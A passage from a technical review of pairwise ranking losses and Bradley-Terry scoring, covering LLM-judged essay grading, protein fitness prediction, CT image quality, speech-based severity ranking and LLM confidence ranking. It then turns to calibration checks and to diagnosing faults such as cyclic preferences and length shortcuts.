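RankNet also gave better marks than fitting one Bradley-Terry score per essay to the same verdicts, at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000. The network can apply what it learns from one essay to similar ones, including essays that were in no comparison. After training on verdicts on 90 per cent of the essays, it reached a QWK of 0.629 on the rest of ASAP, compared with 0.630 when the test essays were included in the comparisons. On TOEFL11, the figures were 0.641 and 0.658.

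Collecting the verdicts takes 10,000 requests to the language model, while marking 180 essays directly takes 180. But once the network has learned from the verdicts, scoring each new essay takes only an embedding and a small calculation.

| Method | Human marks for training | Work for a new essay | QWK on ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with ranking loss and squared error | Yes | One run of a small model | 0.794 |
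| Rank-Then-Score | Yes | Up to 13 language-model steps | 0.794–0.798 |
| LCES, comparing the test essays | No | New comparisons | 0.617–0.670 |
| LCES, trained on other essays | No | One embedding | 0.629 |

The test essays differ between papers, so small differences in the table mean little. NPCR, for instance, scored 0.817 in one paper's comparison and 0.792 in the other's. But the gap of more than 0.1 between methods that use human marks and methods that don't is large enough to matter. On the test essays that LCES used, BERT trained on human marks scored 0.740. If a few hundred marked essays on the same topic are available, training on them is therefore likely to give better grades than collecting verdicts from a model like GPT-4o.

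### Newer language models as judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so their error rates are probably lower. More recent work mostly uses language models to compare texts in related tasks. *PsyScore* (2026), a system that scores essays and writes feedback, used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to compare its feedback with that of other systems. The two models saw each pair twice, with the positions swapped, but did not grade the essays.

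Evidence from other kinds of assessment also favours comparisons. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. Comparing questions in pairs gave a Spearman correlation of 0.404 with their actual difficulty, while rating them one at a time gave 0.183. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of single ratings to the many ties that result because language models tend to use only a few marks.

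The speaking study also shows why a model's agreement with a human marker is limited. Eighty people rated the fluency of 140 speech samples, and their average ratings had a reliability of 0.979. By the standard formula, a single rater's reliability is then only about 0.37, so even a perfect scorer would correlate at about 0.61 with one rater's marks. Essay markers may well be more consistent, but a model that agrees imperfectly with them is not necessarily wrong.

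Accurate comparisons can also hide shifts in the scores themselves. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that language models give different scores to texts in different languages, even though their accuracy on pairs within each language stays high. The paper reports that this accuracy varies by 5 per cent or less, although one reward model's accuracy on safety examples falls from 92 per cent in English to 85 per cent in Russian. The accuracy measure also counts ties as correct. If essay scores shift between languages in this way, a single pass mark for all of them would be unreliable, as it is when scores shift between questions.

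Combining several judges can reduce errors, but the judges differ in quality. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' pairwise probabilities are often inconsistent with one another. It extended the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter for how well each judge distinguishes between texts, and estimated these parameters together with the scores, using only the comparisons. This gave better rankings than averaging the judges' verdicts. Judges with high values of this parameter also tended to avoid cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

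*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, grades answers by comparing them with anchors, which are prepared right and wrong answers to the same question. The method borrows from comparative judgement, in which people compare pieces of student work and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. Claude Sonnet 5 first compares the anchors with one another, which avoids the weakness of the sentiment classifier described earlier. It then compares each new answer with every anchor, in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into partial credit. A mild prior on the scores keeps them finite. The same design would suit student essays, with already graded essays as the anchors.

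## Uses in protein design, medicine and confidence estimation

A program can order any two readings from a laboratory instrument by value, without anyone expressing a preference. This discards the size of the difference between them. Discarding it helps when the order of the readings is more reliable than the distances between them, and otherwise wastes information.

### Measurements distorted by an unknown curve

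Protein engineers mutate a protein's sequence to improve some property, such as its brightness or how tightly it binds a target. They call the measured property fitness. Brookes and colleagues start from a common model of such measurements:

y = g(f(x))

Here x is the sequence, f(x) is a simple underlying quantity, g is an unknown increasing function and y is the measured value. The shape of g can come from the protein's physics or from the instrument, which may stop responding below a detection limit.

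Suppose two mutations each add 1 to an underlying value of 0, and the assay returns the exponential of that value. The assay reads 1.00 for the original protein, 2.72 for each single mutant and 7.39 for the double mutant. Adding the two single effects to the original reading predicts only 4.44 for the double mutant. A model trained with squared error therefore needs a term for an interaction between the mutations, even though their underlying effects add up.

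The pairwise loss avoids this problem because a strictly increasing curve never changes which of two values is larger. The set of pairs and the loss are therefore the same before and after the distortion. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 put the four proteins in the right order without an interaction term. Undoing the curve before fitting a regression also works, but the curve is usually unknown.

### How the distortion multiplies interactions

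A sequence with ten positions and two options at each has 1,024 variants. One can write their fitness exactly as a sum of 1,024 terms: a constant, one term for each position, one for each pair of positions, and so on up to all ten together. A simple fitness function has few large terms. Brookes and colleagues show that distortion can destroy this simplicity, using a theorem about entropy:

H(fitness values) + H(terms) ≥ 10 ln 2

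The entropy H of a list is low when a few entries account for most of its sum of squares, and high when many entries share it. In the extreme case, the curve flattens all but one of the fitness values to zero. Their entropy is then 0, so the entropy of the terms must be at least 10 ln 2, which is its maximum. All 1,024 terms then have the same size, and a model has to learn all of them.

Some regression methods provably need more measurements as the number of large terms grows. Brookes and colleagues extend this result to neural networks only by analogy, and test it by simulation. They generated simple fitness functions on the 1,024 sequences and distorted them with exponential, sigmoid and cubic curves, at 20 strengths each. They trained small networks on 256 randomly chosen sequences and repeated each setting 50 times. The order predicted with squared error became worse as the distortion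 spread fitness over more terms, while the order predicted with the pairwise loss often stayed nearly perfect, even when the entropy was close to its maximum.

Spearman's correlation measures only order, so it might favour the ranking loss. The researchers therefore also judged the squared-error models by Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the relationship between predictions and readings is to a straight line. As the training set grew from 25 to 1,000 sequences, the ranking models still approached their best Spearman correlation sooner than the squared-error models approached their best Pearson correlation. The ranking models did poorly on Pearson's correlation, as expected, because their scores don't account for the curve.

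In another simulation, with readings for all 256 variants of an eight-position sequence, the scores matched the underlying quantity almost perfectly, apart from their zero point and unit. Brookes and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since many other sets of scores give the same order. The loss alone can't explain the match, which must also depend on the network and how it was trained. A ranking loss therefore does not reliably recover the underlying distances.

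### Results on measured proteins

The FLIP benchmark has 15 tasks built from three laboratory datasets. One covers all combinations of mutations at four positions of GB1, a small binding protein. Another covers the outer shell of AAV, a virus used to deliver genes, and the third the heat stability of many proteins. Brookes and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with each loss, ten times per task. The table shows seven of the tasks. "Top tenth" is the share of the best 10 per cent of test sequences that the model identified.

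| Task | Spearman: squared error | Pairwise | Top tenth: squared error | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB1, trained on single mutants | 0.133 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.138 |
| GB1, up to three mutations | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.539 | 0.664 |
| GB1, random split | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| AAV, single mutants | 0.335 | 0.485 | 0.052 | 0.143 |
| AAV, up to two mutations | 0.748 | 0.798 | 0.490 | 0.457 |
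| AAV, trained on low fitness, tested on high | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Heat stability, mixed proteins | 0.349 | 0.453 | 0.636 | 0.616 |

The pairwise loss gave the higher Spearman correlation in 14 of the 15 tasks, with a median gain of 0.043. The exception was GB1 with single mutants, where neither loss worked and results varied widely between runs. Gains were small on the random splits of GB1 and AAV, and on two larger datasets from another benchmark, ProteinGym, where the correlation rose by 0.006 and 0.008. These small gains fit the theory, because with enough similar training data a regression can learn the curve as well.

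Squared error had the higher average for the top tenth in four tasks, contrary to the paper's statement that the pairwise loss never does worse. The two AAV differences are statistically significant, and the variation between runs suggests that the heat stability difference is also real. On AAV with up to two mutations, the pairwise loss improved the overall order but found fewer of the best sequences. A likely reason is that it gives a pair of poor sequences the same weight as a pair of excellent ones, while squared error gives extreme readings more influence.

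Missing the best sequences matters because a laboratory can build only a few candidates. *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution* (2026), for example, includes a test in which a model ranks the measured single changes to a protein, with only ten wells available. The LambdaRank weights described earlier favour the top of the list, so they might suit such a task better than equal weights.

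### Noise and the size of a difference

Brookes and colleagues also built a test case that should be hard for a ranking loss. Half the sequences had a true fitness of 0 and half had 1, and each reading included noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. About half of all pairs therefore compare two sequences of equal fitness, and noise alone decides their order. The pairwise loss treats these orderings as just as certain as the real ones. They have little effect on squared error because the differences between the readings are small.

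After training on 100 sequences, the models were tested on how well they separated the two groups among the other 924. Their AUC was 0.977 with squared error and 0.932 with the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss still worked, but discarding the magnitudes lowered its AUC. In other simulations, where fitness varied continuously, the pairwise loss ordered sequences better than squared error despite added noise.

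If the measurement error is known, a soft target can restore some of the lost information. When two readings differ by 0.1 and each has an error of 0.1, the sequence with the higher reading has about a 76 per cent chance of being the better one, if nothing else is known about them. When they differ by 0.5, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. Using these probabilities as targets in RankNet's general loss would give close pairs less influence without a cut-off.

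A loss can also compare pairs while keeping the size of the difference between them. *Fine-tuning sequence to function deep learning models on large-scale proteomic data* describes a model that predicts how much of a protein different people produce. Its loss adds the squared error of each prediction to the squared error of the predicted difference between each pair of people. The second term averages to twice the variance of the individual errors, so an equal error for everyone doesn't affect it. The combined loss therefore puts more emphasis on differences between people than ordinary squared error does, but an unknown nonlinear distortion in the measurements would affect both.

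A method can also discard magnitudes after training. *Feedback-Calibrated Protein Optimization with Batch-Aligned Tail Arbitration* (2026) fits two predictors to measured fitness values, then converts their predictions to percentile ranks. This puts both on the same scale, so the method can mix them in whatever proportion best reproduces the observed order of the fittest sequences.

### Protein models with few measurements

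Later work has mostly used ranking losses when measurements are scarce. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (Teufel, Kollasch and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIMO, a model that learns from 116 past experiments and then adapts to a new protein. During training, it receives 32 sequences from one experiment with some fitness values hidden, and the pairwise loss compares its scores for the sequences whose values are hidden.

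With 16 measurements of a new protein, PRIMO reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.538 when trained with the ranking loss and 0.528 when trained with squared error. This gap is about as large as the variation between different draws of the 16 measurements, so it is weak evidence that the ranking loss is better. With 128 measurements, the correlation rose to 0.67, compared with 0.63 for a simple linear model.

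A separate test shows how much PRIMO's scores depend on context. The correlation was 0.522 when the model scored new sequences alongside a reference sequence with an arbitrary fitness of 0.5, but −0.257, worse than random, when it scored each sequence alone. Teufel and colleagues conclude that the model works by comparing sequences. The loss probably contributes to this, because it does not fix the zero point of each set's scores. A sequence scored alone is its own set, so the zero point can shift from one sequence to the next and scramble the order.

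Ranking can also help choose which proteins to build next. In *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE*, Roberts, Ji and colleagues (2025) simulated campaigns with three rounds of 16 mutants each. A network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss found many more mutants in the top tenth than the same kind of network trained by regression, but only slightly more than a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The comparison with regression therefore overstates the practical gain, since an engineer could have used a random forest instead.

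Across 20 test proteins, the full FolDE method found a median of 23 per cent more top-tenth mutants than a random forest workflow. Results for individual proteins ranged from 38 per cent fewer to 132 per cent more. Roberts and colleagues credit most of the improvement to a warm start, in which the network learns to rank mutants by a protein language model's scores for how natural they are, before training on measured activity. The ranking loss makes this switch easy because it allows the two kinds of data to have different units and ranges.

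FolDE subtracts each network's mean score before averaging the scores of its five networks, because each network's scores can have a different zero point. It also holds out a fifth of the pairs to decide when to stop training, but drops any held-out pair whose order follows from the training pairs. The remaining held-out pairs are mostly close neighbours in the measured order, the pairs that noise is most likely to reverse.

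As with exam questions, like needs to be compared with like. *AbICL* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two antibodies binds more strongly, comparing only antibodies that bind the same target. The choice of ranking loss may matter less. *Shedding light on neural learning to rank models for anticancer drug prioritization* tests six ranking losses in combination with five ways of representing molecules, and finds no combination consistently best on all measures. It cautions that pooling the measures can hide differences, for example in how well a method finds the best drugs.

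### Quality of CT images

The CT scorer of Demiroglu and colleagues is trained on radiologists' quality ratings of low-dose scans, from 0 (bad) to 4 (excellent). Low doses reduce patients' radiation exposure but make images noisier. The dataset has 1,000 training images and 300 test images. In the main runs, the loss used only pairs with different ratings, with a temperature of 0.5 and no regression term. A sigmoid kept the scores between 0 and 4.

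| Training loss | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.9411 | 0.9425 | 0.8044 |
| Pairwise | 0.9575 | 0.9561 | 0.8301 |

Kendall's correlation also measures order, by counting pairs. The pairwise loss did better on all three measures. Demiroglu and colleagues also report the highest total of the three measures on this public challenge, 2.7436 against 2.7427 for the previous winner, but that lead is far too small to be meaningful with 300 images.

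The proposed explanation for ranking's advantage is its robustness to noise in the ratings, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The two-group protein simulation shows that the opposite can happen, because ranking treats a pair of images with nearly equal ratings the same as a pair at opposite ends of the scale.

None of the three correlations measures how close the predicted scores are to the actual ratings. Demiroglu and colleagues trained five models on different parts of the data and, because a ranking loss can overfit to the order, chose the one with the smallest average error in points on held-out images. They don't report that error for the test images. A hospital that wanted to repeat every scan rated below 2 would need to know it.

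### Severity of schizophrenia from speech

When clinicians are scarce, knowing which patients are most severely ill may matter more than predicting an exact severity score. Premananth, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention*, used 140 recorded interviews with 39 people, some with schizophrenia and some healthy. Clinicians had rated each person's symptoms on a standard scale, with totals from 19 to 62. The method has three steps:

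1. A network receives the speech features of two interviews and learns, with cross-entropy, to predict which has the higher severity score. Training leaves out ties.
2. The network compares the test interviews in pairs.
3. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the predicted results into one strength per interview, and the strengths give the ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model is therefore applied only after training, unlike in RankNet. It also has little effect on the order here, because ranking by fitted strength gives the same order as counting wins if every interview is compared with every other one once. Most of the work is in the comparisons, since a third of the interviews, about 47, form 1,081 pairs.

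The next table compares the method with an earlier regression model, on all the data and on smaller subsets.

| Share of data | Spearman: regression | Pairwise | NDCG: regression | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.688 | 0.677 | 0.607 | 0.660 |
| 90% | 0.643 | 0.647 | 0.495 | 0.624 |
| 80% | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.471 | 0.628 |
| 70% | 0.629 | 0.638 | 0.528 | 0.554 |

With about 47 test interviews at a time, chance could easily produce the differences in Spearman correlation. The differences in NDCG are larger, but the NDCG values don't fit the formula that Premananth and colleagues describe, which uses the severity scores directly. With scores between 19 and 62, even the worst possible order of 47 interviews would get more than 0.7 from this formula, so they must have calculated NDCG in some other way.

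Of the interviews in the most severe third, the regression model placed an average of 3.67 outside that third, and the pairwise model about one. This result matters most for deciding whom to see first, but it rests on about 16 interviews in each test set. The paper doesn't state whether all of a person's interviews stayed on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, a network could do well partly by recognising voices.

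### Ranking answers by confidence

A language model's answers can also be ranked by its confidence in them. Models asked to state their confidence as a number often repeat a few values. GPT-4, for instance, gave 0.9 for half of the questions in an earlier study. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) instead showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They compared each question with up to 15 others chosen at random, then used Bradley-Terry, Elo or TrueSkill (a rating system that also tracks uncertainty) to turn the choices into one score per question.

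The tests covered 14 multiple-choice datasets with 250 questions each. The main measure is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps when it withholds the least confident ones, averaged over every share it might keep. If a model gets two of four answers right and ranks both above the wrong ones, keeping one, two, three or four answers gives accuracies of 100, 100, 67 and 50 per cent, an average of 79. Ranking both wrong answers first gives an average of 21. The table shows how many points the comparisons added, using the best of the three rating methods for each model. Self-consistency here means asking 15 times for an answer and a confidence, then combining the results.

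| Model | Gain over stated confidence | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The comparisons therefore improved the order of the answers, though only slightly for some models. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the small gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the better quality of its stated confidence. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the advantage may be smaller for newer models if they have also become better at stating confidence. When GPT-4o had to judge the questions without seeing the answers, its average fell from 87.2 to 81.9 per cent. Asking it to reason before choosing did not help.

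The choice of rating method made little difference. For Llama, the averages were 81.9 per cent with Elo, 82.1 with Bradley-Terry and 82.3 with TrueSkill. Elo did well even though the paper's algorithm uses one number, K, for both the scale of the ratings and the size of each update, which chess sets separately. After one comparison between two equally rated questions, the predicted chance that the winner would win again rises from 50 to 91 per cent, whatever the value of K. K only changes the units of the ratings, which the final rescaling removes, so tuning K can't improve the result.

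That rescaling gives the lowest-rated question a confidence of 0 and the highest-rated a confidence of 1. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes the same approach for programming questions, with a scale from 0 to 100. These numbers look like probabilities, but each one depends on the other questions in the set.

Shrivastava and colleagues left out calibration error because a model that is right half the time can score perfectly on it by always stating 50 per cent confidence. That is a good reason to also measure how well confidence scores rank answers, but without a calibration measure the stated probabilities go untested. They later call relative confidences "more calibrated" than absolute ones, which their results don't show. A system can use the ranking directly if it only needs to send its least certain answers to a person, but before it reports a 90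 per cent chance of being right, its scores must be calibrated on questions with known answers.

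## Checking a trained scorer and diagnosing faults

A trained scorer needs four checks on items it has not seen, two on the order of its scores and two on their values. The order checks come first because rescaling the scores can correct bad values but not a bad order. In the example, a model has scored eight essays that markers graded from 1 to 6.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
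| Score | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Grade | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

### Order agreement by label gap

Two of the 28 pairs have tied grades (B with C, and G with H). The scores order 21 of the other 26 correctly, so order agreement, which many papers call pair accuracy, is 81 per cent. Essay E scores above three better essays, and F, the best essay, scores below G and H.

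| Label gap | Pairs | Correct | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 3 or more | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Overall pairwise accuracy depends heavily on the grade gaps in the test set. The same model would get 100 per cent on pairs of essays with widely separated grades and little better than chance on pairs with neighbouring grades. Pairs with equal predicted scores but different grades count as half correct.

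### A rank correlation that handles ties

Kendall's tau-b subtracts the number of misordered pairs D from the number of correctly ordered pairs C and corrects for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T_grade)(N − T_score))

N is the total number of pairs, and the T terms count the pairs tied in grade and the pairs tied in score. Here τ_b is 16/√(26 × 28), or 0.59.

A model that never gives two essays the same score cannot reach a tau-b of 1 if some grades are tied. Its maximum is the square root of the share of pairs with different grades, and that maximum is 0.96 here. If there are only two grades and 90 per cent of answers get the same one, the maximum is about 0.42. A low tau-b on skewed labels may therefore be close to the best possible value, and comparing tau-b across datasets can mislead.

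### A reliability table for pairs

The next check compares predicted with observed frequencies. Each pair lists the higher-scored essay first, and the outcome is a success if that essay also has the higher grade. Listing the higher-graded essay first would make every outcome a success. The last column shows the predictions after doubling every score.

| Original score gap | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Predicted after doubling |
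|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 65% | 60% | 77% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 77% | 67% | 92% |
| 1.8 | 5 | 86% | 80% | 97% |
| 2.4 or more | 10 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The calibration error, weighted by the number of pairs, is 6.4 percentage points for the original scores and 12.5 after doubling them. Doubling also raises the average pairwise loss from 0.404 to 0.493. A real check needs far more essays and a confidence interval computed by resampling whole essays. A separate table for each subject also helps, because overconfidence in one subject can cancel underconfidence in another.

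### Error against the grade scale

The last check treats each score as a predicted grade and measures its error. The original scores are off by 0.83 grades on average, while giving every essay a 3.5 would be off by 1.38. Doubling the scores makes all of them too high and raises the average error to 3.58.

| Check | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Order agreement | 81% | 81% |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.59 | 0.59 |
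| Calibration error for pairs | 6.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Mean error in grades | 0.83 | 3.58 |

Adding 2 to every score would change only the last row. If only the last two checks fail, fitting a calibration map is usually enough. If the first two fail, the model needs better data or further training.

### What calibration of a ranking can mean

Pairs are the smallest rankings. Thies and colleagues define calibration for models that give a probability to every possible order of a set of items:

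- *Full-rank calibration*: among cases with the same predicted distribution, every complete order occurs as often as predicted.
- *Sub-k calibration*: the same holds for the order of any k of the items. With k = 2 this is pair calibration.
- *Top-k calibration*: the same holds for which items take the first k places, and in what order.
- *Rankwise calibration*: each complete order, taken by itself, occurs as often as predicted. Errors for different groups of cases can cancel out.

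Full-rank calibration is strictly stronger than each of the other three types. For example, suppose half of all readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so a model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings by choosing the first item with probability proportional to its strength, then choosing the second the same way from those left, and so on. With equal scores, it gives B a one-in-three chance of coming first, although no reader puts B first. A system that shows only the top item therefore needs a direct check of top-1 calibration.

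Thies and colleagues advise checking calibration on pairs first. If the calibration error on pairs is above about 0.1, longer rankings will not be calibrated either. A low error on long rankings is weak evidence of calibration, because 15 films have 1.3 trillion possible orders, so nearly every predicted and observed frequency is close to zero.

The paper also reports tests of reward models on RewardBench 2, where one of four responses is correct. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. But the formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four, which doesn't always give valid probabilities. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Taking exponentials first, as Plackett-Luce requires, gives 0.64, 0.24,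 0.09 and 0.03. If the code used the printed formula, the results are weak evidence about calibration.

### Testing whether the ranking term helped

A model may do well on all four checks for reasons other than the ranking loss. Testing whether the loss is responsible requires training the same model on the same data with the ranking weight set to zero, tuning both versions equally and repeating each with several random seeds. In REC-CBM, the relevant comparison is with the variant that lacks only the pairwise term, which Zhao and colleagues label OPCC. Their plain concept model is unsuitable because it also lacks the dimension-specific queries and the error-correction layer.

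Removing any one of these three components lowered grade accuracy on at least two of the three datasets, so the ranking term seems to help on two and perhaps not on the third.

### Common faults

| Fault | Sign | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | Repeated comparisons of three items keep favouring one direction around the cycle | Different qualities decide different pairs | Score each quality separately, or give each item more than one number |
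| Raters with different standards | Order agreement is higher within one rater's labels than across raters | Pairs set a strict mark against a lenient one | Pair only labels from the same rater |
| Noisy adjacent levels | Agreement is near 50% at a label gap of 1 but high at larger gaps | Markers disagree about borderline items | Re-mark a sample, then soften or merge labels |
| Shortcut such as length | Agreement collapses when the better item is shorter | Length predicts the order in most training pairs | Balance the pairs by length |
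| New questions | Results are good for new answers to old questions but poor for new questions | The model relies on cues from particular questions, or its zero point shifts | Train on more questions and add anchors |
| Similar items stay misordered | Errors concentrate in pairs with similar representations | These pairs produce small gradients | Weight pairs by inverse distance |

### Preferences that run in cycles

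In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any three items must cancel:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can fit all the pair probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also notes that a single non-zero sum rules out any scalar reward. The sum can be non-zero even when the observed preferences give a consistent order. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model requires A to beat C at 6 to 1. If A is instead observed to beat C at 2 to 1, the order is still A, B, C, but the sum is ln 3, or about 1.10.

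A cycle in single results is much weaker evidence, because chance produces cycles too. If the true odds are 3 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 6 to 1 for A over C, the model is exactly right, yet one round of three comparisons forms a cycle one time in seven. The two directions, A over B over C over A and its reverse, are equally likely. A real cycle would favour one direction, so repeating the comparisons separates it from noise.

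*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers, tested language-model judges on triples of answers to the same question. The test needs two verdicts that form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, which a third verdict of C over A would contradict. The violation rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Noise alone could produce rates of this size. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports that explanation, since it found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts generally became less consistent as the systems it compared came closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. Removing contradictory judgments from the training data, as *ELSPR* (2025) does, is a reasonable remedy for noise of this kind.

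According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real cycles can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. They can also come from pooling the rankings of people who are each consistent. If three markers rank the same answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Labels from a single marker cannot form a cycle, because numbers on one scale always have an order.

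Bradley-Terry scores fit a strong cycle poorly. If each preference in a three-item cycle holds 90 per cent of the time, the best fit gives all three items the same score and every pair a 50 per cent chance. Its loss is 0.693, compared with 0.325 for the true probabilities. Replacing the sigmoid with another rising curve does not help because, as Fang and colleagues explain, such models all imply strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. To locate the problem, *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures the distance between each pair's Bradley-Terry probability and its observed one, and uses these distances to define how intransitive a dataset is.

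*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead gives each item a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each item is a point on a circle, and the sine of the angle between two points determines which is preferred. Three points 120 degrees apart then behave like rock, paper and scissors. Swapping two items flips the sign of the sine, so their chances of being preferred still add up to 1. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also relies on this sign change. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) limits the complexity of the pattern so that a model can learn it from incomplete data, and reports better results than Bradley-Terry in simulations and on real data.

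These models predict pairwise comparisons better but no longer give each item a single score, which grading requires. Scoring each quality separately and combining the scores with openly chosen weights is usually better for that purpose.

### Raters with different standards

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality and found that annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 only 10 per cent of the time, while another did so 81 per cent of the time. If a strict rater gives a good item 3 and a lenient rater gives a worse one 4, pairing those ratings trains the model on the wrong order. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared items directly, with rank correlations to the consensus of 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings.

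Forming each pair from a single rater's labels removes the effect of differences in strictness between raters. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response before comparing them, and any bias the two responses share cancels. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) formed pairs this way to compare ratings fairly with direct comparisons. Raters still agreed more on the direct comparisons, so strictness does not explain all the disagreement.

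*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting each annotator's loss by a measure of reliability, such as whether the person gives the same answer later or when the question is framed differently. This reduces the influence of careless raters but not of strict ones, who may be perfectly consistent.

Sometimes raters disagree because they want different things. If half of them prefer A 90 per cent of the time and the other half prefer B 90 per cent of the time, the pooled result is 50 per cent, the same as if every rater were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify such groups, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Datasets should therefore record who made each judgment and, where possible, include longer rankings from the same person.

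### Noisy adjacent levels

Low agreement at a label gap of 1 may come from noise in the labels instead of the model. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, describes two sources of this noise: annotators must break ties subjectively when they compare two similar videos, and ratings on a scale vary most at the boundaries between levels. It cites a video dataset where agreement between raters in one trial was barely above chance.

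Marking a sample of pairs twice shows how much agreement is possible. If a recorded order is right with probability q and the two markings make independent errors, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 68 per cent agreement implies that q is 0.8. A model that orders 90 per cent of these pairs correctly will match only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, of the recorded orders. A measured 74 per cent could therefore be an excellent result.

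If the noise is this large, a soft target of 0.8 for pairs from adjacent levels is more accurate than treating every order as certain. Leaving these pairs out is simpler but removes the only direct evidence about how adjacent levels compare. If markers cannot tell two levels apart at all, the levels should be merged.

### A shortcut that orders the training pairs

Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs. One model orders 80 per cent of pairs correctly, whether the better answer is longer or shorter. Another orders 95 per cent correctly when the better answer is longer but only 45 per cent when it is shorter. Both have an overall order agreement of 80 per cent, so the second model's weakness on shorter answers is visible only when the pairs are split by whether the better answer is longer.

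The cycle test cannot detect labelers' habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats, because, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, such a preference fits Bradley-Terry scores perfectly. If a familiar format adds 1 to an answer's score, that answer will outscore one in an unfamiliar format whose content is better by 0.6. The reliability table may look good too, because the test labels contain the same habit. Detecting it requires labels from people who judged the content more carefully, or answers that differ only in format.

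A quick test for length bias is to pad an answer with empty sentences and score it again. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30%, giving the second group a weight of 7/3 balances the data, so that length alone no longer predicts the order. This weighting also removes some real information if good answers tend to be longer because they cover more.

### Applying the scorer to new questions

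Sun and colleagues contrast leaderboards with reward modelling, both of which use the Bradley-Terry model. One public leaderboard compared 130 language models in 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate N separate scores, which requires a number that grows at least as fast as N log N. A reward model works only because it computes scores from features that responses share, and those features may not indicate quality on a new kind of question.

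The test set should therefore include new answers to old questions and answers to new questions. If order agreement falls only on the new questions, the model has probably learned question-specific cues, and labelling answers to more questions is likely to help more than labelling more answers to the old ones. If the order within each new question is good but the average error differs between questions, the zero point has shifted, and a few anchors per question can correct it.

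### Similar items receive weak corrections

The slope of the pairwise loss depends only on the score gap, but the change to the model's weights also depends on how differently the model represents the two items. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that this dependence can leave subtle errors uncorrected.

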